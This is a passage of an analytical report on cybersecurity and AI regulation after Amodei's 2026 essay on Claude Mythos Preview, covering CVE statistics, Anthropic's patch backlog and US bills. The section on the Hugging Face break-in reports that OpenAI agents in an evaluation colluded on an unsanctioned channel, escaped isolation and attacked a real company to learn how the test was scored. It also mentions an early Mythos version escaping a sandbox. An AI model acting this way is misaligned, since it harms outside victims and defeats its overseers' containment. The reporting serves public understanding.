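Incremental risk also becomes an easier defence once several companies have models as capable as Mythos. Each could say that its own model adds little risk beyond that of models already on sale, even if attackers have far better tools than they did a year earlier. A law of the kind Amodei wants would have to specify whether evaluators should consider what other models can already do.

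## What happened to cybersecurity after the essay

Amodei's claim about security was partly a forecast, and in June most of the evidence for it came from tests. By November 2026, researchers had found more than twice as many software flaws as in all of 2025. Attackers had also exploited more flaws, but by most counts that increase was much smaller.

### The flood of flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

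Before June, Microsoft's monthly security updates fixed about 100 flaws each. The July update fixed more than 630. The number fell in August, then rose again.

| Update | Flaws fixed | Rated critical | Already exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 975 | 121 | 3 |
| October | 1,415 | 85 | 1 |
| November | 1,093 | 63 | 1 |

Krebs's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft's October update alone fixed more flaws than the company fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) says models from both Anthropic and OpenAI "opened the floodgates", so Claude Mythos Preview was at most one of the causes.

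Attackers had already used five of the 3,483 flaws in the table, or about one in 700, when Microsoft released the fixes. That figure leaves out attacks that came after the patch. Anthropic had tested that danger in June by giving Mythos Preview the patches for 21 Windows flaws. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that the November update fixed 535 flaws that let an attacker gain extra privileges. Many may be hard to exploit, but an attacker with a similar model now has far more patches to study each month than Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview.

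It is not clear how long the surge in vulnerabilities will last. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence unit of the network company Cisco, expect it to level off once AI has searched through old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). David Sacks made much the same prediction in the spring, arguing that the bugs were already in the code. Google's researchers expect AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term. Both forecasts could be right, since searching old code could take years.

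The CVE totals also exaggerate the change somewhat. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total even if software gets no worse, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of flaws and attacks. Some entries are also false. In July, the creator of SQLite, a widely used database program, had to fight to get one withdrawn. An AI had invented the flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10, and the US agencies NIST and CISA and the Dutch cybersecurity centre had all repeated the warning, according to *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

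### How many flaws attackers used

VulnCheck put the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4% in November and described it as stable. If the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4%, the 48,150 CVEs of 2025 would include about 670 exploited flaws, and the 100,222 of 2026 would include about 1,400.

But over a longer period the share has fallen, from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity (2026) in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. VulnCheck calculates the share by dividing the number of flaws it adds to its catalogue of exploited flaws by the number of new CVEs in the same period. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws in 2025, equal to about 1.8% of the number of new CVEs that year. The simple calculation therefore uses too low a figure for 2025 and overstates the increase.

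Direct counts of exploited flaws mostly show smaller rises. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's growth figure as almost 100%, perhaps because Google compared the same months of both years. Talos and *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) both used the list of flaws confirmed in attacks that CISA, a US government agency, maintains.

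| Source | Period | New CVEs | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Google | January to August 2026, against all of 2025 | Monthly number doubled from January to August | 141, against 127 |
| Cisco Talos | October 2026, against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| KBY Technologies | 2026 to 27 November, against 2025 | Not given | 324, against 224 (up 45%) |

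One figure suggests that exploitation rose much faster in the autumn, though it may measure something else. Cornelißen, citing a report in The Register, says VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. Garrity had counted 495 by the end of June, so VulnCheck would have had to add nearly 870 in four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had only 674 by the end of August.

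Attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after it becomes public, and evidence of an attack can take even longer to emerge, so Garrity thought it was too early to say whether exploitation would catch up with the rise in CVEs. His figures also end in June, when few people outside Project Glasswing had used a Mythos-class model for long.

None of these counts measures harm, which was what Amodei warned about. A flaw in an obscure website plug-in counts as much as one that gives attackers access to a bank's network. Website management systems, many of them with vulnerable WordPress plug-ins, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of the year. A flaw may also affect one victim or thousands, and a catalogue entry rarely shows whether the attacker used AI.

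### Faster attacks on known flaws

In the June post on N-days, Xiao and colleagues had warned that AI would shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Google's findings are consistent with that warning. The company's researchers attributed the rise in exploited flaws to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They thought attackers might be using language models to compare versions of a program, read security notices and adapt demonstration code.

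Their main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust software discovered by Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent. Within four days of the flaw becoming public, one group of attackers was using it, and within a week five more were. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software, including cryptocurrency miners. The case shows how quickly attackers can act on a flaw that AI has found, but not that they used AI themselves. It also dates from February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

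VulnCheck's figures on speed are mixed. The median time between a CVE's publication and its appearance in VulnCheck's catalogue fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. However, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in that half-year, in line with VulnCheck's counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Attackers were therefore getting to known flaws sooner on average, but these figures show no surge of attacks on new ones.

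CISA had already tightened its rules for US federal agencies. On 10 June, the day Amodei published his essay, it told them to set patching deadlines by risk instead of relying on a severity score. The deadline depends on four questions:

- whether the system is reachable from the internet
- whether attackers are known to be using the flaw
- whether the whole attack can run automatically
- how much control it gives the attacker

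In the worst cases, the directive gives an agency three days to install the patch and requires it to check whether attackers have already broken in. This directly addresses the danger shown in the June tests, whichever company's model the attacker uses. But the directive binds only federal agencies, so banks, hospitals and power companies don't have to follow it.

### Glasswing's results

Garrity identified 1,061 flaws listed in two datasets as discovered with AI's help, and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. This is close to the share for all flaws, so flaws discovered with AI did not seem unusually attractive to attackers.

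He then looked at Project Glasswing separately. By his count, the 23,019 possible flaws that Anthropic announced in May had led to 126 published CVEs by July, and attackers had exploited one of them. He concluded that AI's ability to find flaws had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though he called the impact "real but modest".

The one-in-126 figure is only weak evidence that Glasswing's findings are harmless. Anthropic keeps the details of unpatched flaws secret, so attackers can't use its reports to exploit them. If secrecy works, few of the findings should turn up in attacks.

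By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. This probably understates Mythos Preview's contribution, because Glasswing partners don't have to credit Anthropic when they use the model to find flaws in their own products. Even so, most of the year's new CVEs evidently came from researchers and companies using other tools or models.

VulnCheck's sharper criticism was of Anthropic's record-keeping. In July, Anthropic's public ledger still contained only the 1,611 entries it launched with in May, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. After five months, VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* praised tools like Claude for finding flaws but complained of many discrepancies in Anthropic's published data.

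Sources disagree about how many of the flaws have been repaired. Garrity (2026) wrote that only 27 patches had been released for the 1,611 findings by 21 July, but Anthropic's dashboard had counted 97 patched flaws in May. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an article in Infosecurity Magazine, reported VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, or 5,083 in total. Anthropic's own November figures were 629 patched out of 5,087. The totals nearly match, so the disagreement is mainly about how many flaws were fixed. The ledger may lag behind the dashboard, but readers cannot easily tell.

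### Slow repairs

According to Anthropic's own figures, the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch rose from about 1,500 on 22 May to almost 4,500 on 2 November. At the average pace of repair over those five months, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

According to the security company SecurityPal (2026), Anthropic had acknowledged in the spring that slow patching was a problem and said that high-severity bugs took about two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out the thousands of bugs that maintainers had not yet fixed.

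Slow repairs support Amodei's warning because any attacker who independently finds an unpatched flaw can exploit it. If Mythos-class models spread as quickly as Anthropic expected, attackers may soon be able to find many of the same flaws before they are patched. SecurityPal adds that knowledge of a flaw can leak, so finding thousands without fixing them may itself be dangerous.

The same backlog supports criticism of Glasswing, because a head start in finding flaws does little good if the repairs come too late. Anthropic gave far more in usage credits, which pay for searching, than in donations to the groups that maintain open-source software. A critic could also argue that maintainers are slow because many of the reports are unimportant.

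The curl project's experience gives that last argument some support. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, and it handles only serious ones in private. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, attributed the change to a wave of reports driven in large part by researchers using AI tools. More than 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were below high severity. He thinks getting more people to help assess and fix such flaws is worth more than keeping them secret.

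But curl is unusually well tested, and reviewers had confirmed most of the high and critical ratings they checked across Glasswing's open-source findings. The backlog therefore probably contains many minor flaws and a substantial number of serious ones. Repair needs more money and people, and both Amodei and many of his critics could support providing them.

### AI in attackers' hands

Some attackers now use AI to carry out attacks as well as to find bugs. In November, *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l’IA trouver et exploiter* (Loupia, 2026) described a tool that Google had discovered on an unprotected server. The attackers had given AI the whole job of attacking websites and were mainly interested in French media and education sites. The case supports Amodei's general claim that AI makes real attacks easier. It may also support his claim about Mythos-class models, depending on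 which model the attackers used.

Attackers can also try to steal other people's access to AI models. VulnCheck exposes vulnerable machines to the internet to observe attacks. On machines running LangFlow, a program for building AI applications, it saw attackers steal login credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. A criminal with a stolen account can use the same models as its owner, so Anthropic's customer checks protect a restricted model only if customers guard their accounts. In June, one unnamed source had suspected a China-linked group of obtaining Mythos, but that report did not describe any attack.

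Access widened over the same months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Some users of the public model could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. If the filters had become more accurate, this helped defenders without helping attackers, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they had. On 6 October, Anthropic also opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals could apply to use models with fewer blocks. Glasswing members moved into its Specialized Access tier.

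On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and 126 other organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, warned in an open letter that current defences would not hold much longer against AI-driven attacks (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA estiment que les cyberdéfenses actuelles ne tiendront bientôt*). They called on companies and governments to act immediately. The range of signatories makes it harder to dismiss the warning as Anthropic's marketing, though several of them sell AI models or security products and would benefit from more spending on defence.

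### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

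OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and Axios reports that the company paused some work on its models afterwards. In September, Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test, according to a headline in The Record.

These incidents support Sacks's point that the danger is not unique to Mythos Preview, but they also strengthen Amodei's case for rules that cover every leading developer.

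The break-in also supports the essay's forecast that AI systems acting outside human control might follow soon after the cyber risks. It is much better evidence for this than anything in the Mythos Preview system card. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to try. The OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a test, and hundreds of them worked together through a channel nobody had approved.

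This is still limited evidence. The agents were in a hacking evaluation, so breaking into computers was close to the work OpenAI had given them. Their aim of learning how the test was scored was also narrow, and far from the catastrophic loss of control that worries many AI researchers. But the victim was a real company, and the isolation that should have contained the agents failed.

A government power to block releases might not have prevented the break-in, because these agents caused the damage during a test. The reporting rule in Anthropic's framework would have applied only after the break-in. To prevent such an incident, a regulator would also need rules for how developers contain their models during testing.

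## Mythos Preview in the regulation debate, July to December 2026

By July, the argument in Washington was about details: who would license the evaluators, which companies a law would cover and who could stop a release. Claude Mythos Preview had helped start this debate, but the proposals showed little sign of its influence.

The best evidence that the model persuaded anyone concerns the White House. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of AI laws up to June 2026, states that Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of flaws led the administration to consider government review before release, for the first time in Trump's second term. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the aim was for such models to be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". But the order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary, so Mythos Preview had convinced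 officials that such models needed attention but not binding rules.

### Three chief executives

In July, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared Amodei's essay with proposals by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. All three cited cyber and biological dangers and wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before the public could use them, but they disagreed about who should be in charge.

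- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aircraft.
- Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States, modelled on the UN's nuclear agency. It would certify companies and countries, and those that failed could lose access to frontier models and markets.

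Axios does not report that Altman or Hassabis relied on Mythos Preview. It says that officials had twice improvised regulation that summer because of fears about hacking, but those cases involved Anthropic's June models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Two of the three companies had also held similar views for years. OpenAI openly favoured licensing powerful models in 2023, as CSIS notes. Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests in July 2023, almost three years before Mythos Preview. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still links to that testimony as an example of the regulation Anthropic has supported. Mythos Preview was therefore not the source of these ideas, though it may have made it easier to win support for them.

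### The bills in Congress

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. They released their first draft in early June, before Amodei's essay came out. The bill names no AI model or company and has no section explaining why Congress should act, so its text does not show whether Mythos Preview influenced it.

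The duties increase with a developer's size.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
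| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

The bill would give the Commerce Secretary the blocking power Amodei had asked for. The Secretary could suspend a model's release, development or use inside the company if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days, and in an emergency the Secretary could issue it without warning. The developer could demand a hearing but, except on constitutional claims, could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order.

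Two clauses would have mattered in the events of the spring and summer. One lets a developer delay publishing its report on a model released confidentially for security reasons, provided the government receives the report. This would suit a programme like Project Glasswing but would equally suit a military contract, so it is poor evidence of influence. The other makes these emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make a repeat of the June suspension harder, though perhaps not by much. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had justified the suspension by the danger of foreign military use, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

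The bill also partly rules out defending a model by pointing out that rivals' models do the same. Information publicly available elsewhere does not count towards catastrophic risk, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind. However, the clause on weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's public model makes that help publicly available.

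Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, announced a different approach, the Secure AI Act, on 21 July. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the agency could only offer guidance, and that developers would not need its approval or have to fix any problems it found. A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

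Warner's bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than the computing power used to train it, so it could cover a small but dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act would miss. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview influenced Warner's choice of the NSA. The agency had been using the model since April, but Trump's June order had already given the NSA's director a central role in testing, and King & Spalding's summary does not mention Mythos.

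### The charge of regulatory capture

The most common objection to all these plans was that they could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the established companies they are meant to restrain.

Complying with safety rules has fixed costs, such as lawyers, security staff, evaluators and reports. These costs are negligible for a company with billions in revenue but might be significant for a small competitor. Anthropic would also gain relative to its rivals, because it already does most of what such a law would require. The largest companies also have the most influence over how officials write the tests.

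Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the copies cannot be recalled. A regulator who judges models with their safeguards on will therefore tend to favour companies like Anthropic over developers who publish their weights. If open models disappeared as a result, businesses that now run their own copies would have to rent access from one of the large companies.

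The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, makes much of this case. Miller compares Amodei to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic drugs and makes it too expensive for its competitors. He argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex rules. As evidence of Amodei's intentions, Miller quotes his Senate testimony that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path", without mentioning that the testimony was three years old. Amodei held that view long before Anthropic had Mythos Preview to protect, although the company was already competing with open models.

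In August, the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture, and on 15 August Amodei answered his critics in a long post on X.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, for example by exempting developers with low revenue or low spending on training. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but he blamed the cost of computing, not regulation. In his view, open models only shift that power to whoever owns the most chips. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that Amodei wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular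 risks, and that he now also supported a body like FINRA. Critics could object to that last position because an industry-funded regulator is easier to capture than a federal agency.

Sacks replied that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and put the United States behind China, which would not accept the same limits. Kahn quotes Sacks as summarizing the disagreement this way: Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". Neither Kahn's nor Ma's account of the exchange mentions Mythos Preview, although the model is a good test of Sacks's principle because distributing it widely would have given a powerful tool to more defenders and more attackers.

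The thresholds are a good answer to Miller's example. A ten-person start-up would fall far below the financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have no duties unless it trained a very large model. It is unclear, however, whether a small company that adapts someone else's large open model would count as its developer, because the bill counts the computing power used for the original training as well as for later changes.

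The cost of an audit is also small compared with the cost of building these models. It is uncertain what evaluators would charge under a new law, but suppose the fee were $10 million a year. A developer that only just qualified as "very large" would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the fee would add about 0.3%. Delay could cost far more. Sacks's point about queues is a serious objection to a law that makes developers wait for approval, as Amodei proposed in 2023. It is much weaker against Anthropic's 2026 framework, which does not clearly require approval before release, or against Warner's bill, which sets a fixed period of 21 days.

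Kahn replied that many regulated industries thrive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. He conceded that large restaurant chains probably find compliance easier. He also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States for labelling AI-generated content.

Restaurants are a favourable comparison for regulation, since they cost relatively little to open. Amodei's own comparison is less favourable, because Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. The high cost of designing an aircraft explains much of that concentration, and the cost of training may concentrate the AI industry too, whatever the rules are. On balance, the capture argument is weak as a defence of small start-ups but much stronger as a defence of well-funded developers of open models and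 the businesses that depend on them, because exempting small companies helps neither group.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill was narrower than the essay in several ways.

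| Subject | Amodei's essay and framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A qualified third party | An evaluator with a government licence | An evaluator that registers with the Commerce Department and certifies itself |
| Who can block a model | The government; the framework lists several methods, including lawsuits | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
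| Grounds for blocking | "Unacceptable" risk in the essay; significant risk of catastrophe, or failures in reporting or evaluation, in the framework | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the same limits |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyber and other weapons, autonomous crimes, loss of control | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control |
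| State laws | Override only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides the same kinds of rules, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

The row on dangers covers only the grounds for blocking. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds useful provisions in other parts of the draft on automated AI research, company security and models that escape containment, and considers these better than the FRONTIER Act's. He still judges the draft much weaker overall.

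He objected mainly to the court procedure. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

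Mythos Preview was Amodei's main evidence for a blocking power, but it would probably not have met this high standard for using the power Anthropic drafted. Even if Anthropic had planned to release the model to everyone without filters, a government lawyer would have struggled to prove from the test results public in June that $1 billion in damage was imminent.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft also gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. States would lose much of their power to do so.

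These complaints are almost the opposite of the capture argument. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would ask for demanding audits, but Anthropic's draft allowed lenient ones. Hashim saw a different kind of self-interest: he thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself because the government had already targeted it. Its fear of the government was reasonable after the Pentagon dispute and the June suspension, and the essay had openly asked for protection against political favouritism. But a court procedure designed to stop officials abusing their power also makes it harder for them to act in a real emergency.

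### Anthropic's response

Within days, Anthropic promised changes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) reprints much of Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic hoped to see in law. He wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

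Cimino mostly defended the draft's approach to blocking models. He argued that the power to stop a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the power could never be used. He said the damage limits came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Stanciuc, however, reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both accounts can be true if the bar applies only to suspensions over catastrophic risk.

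Mowshowitz, the AI commentator who writes as Zvi, was not satisfied. He argued that some AI mistakes cannot be undone, so the government must be able to take a model down before arguing about it. In his view, the suspension of Fable 5 showed that the government could already do this, but in a damaging and improvised way. He thought a formal procedure with a quick court challenge would be better. The FRONTIER Act is closer to that procedure than Anthropic's draft, although it makes the developer wait for a final order before bringing most challenges.

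Amodei went further than Cimino in a post in early December. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces the post in translation. He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad, but he denied that the company had given up on strict regulation. He said Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', and rules that could delay or block a dangerous release. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

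He also wanted waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI, which the June essay had not proposed. By then his case had moved beyond Mythos Preview. In September he had called for developers to improve their models more slowly, giving as his first reason how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. His critics also cited newer evidence. Hashim argued that a summer of incidents with out-of-control AI systems had made stronger laws possible, and Mowshowitz cited the Hugging Face break-in when he discussed the damage limits. These arguments concern AI systems acting on their own, whereas the fears raised by Mythos Preview had mainly been about how people might use it.

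### The law in December 2026

By early December, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, Warner's bill or any version of Anthropic's draft. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Federal testing before release remains voluntary under the June executive order. The government can still try to use export controls against a model, as it did in June, but no federal law was written to block dangerous AI.

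California, New York and Illinois have gone further, with laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans. According to CSIS, Illinois also requires outside evaluation, which California and New York leave to the developer's choice. Illinois has therefore adopted part of what Amodei asked for. None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement that was among the most disputed parts of California's vetoed SB 1047.

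Courts can also hold AI developers accountable. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A successful suit could make every developer more careful without any new agency or licence. This approach resembles the after-the-fact liability that Anthropic preferred in 2024. But California sued over a break-in that had already happened, while the case in June against releasing a model like Mythos Preview rested on attacks that had not.
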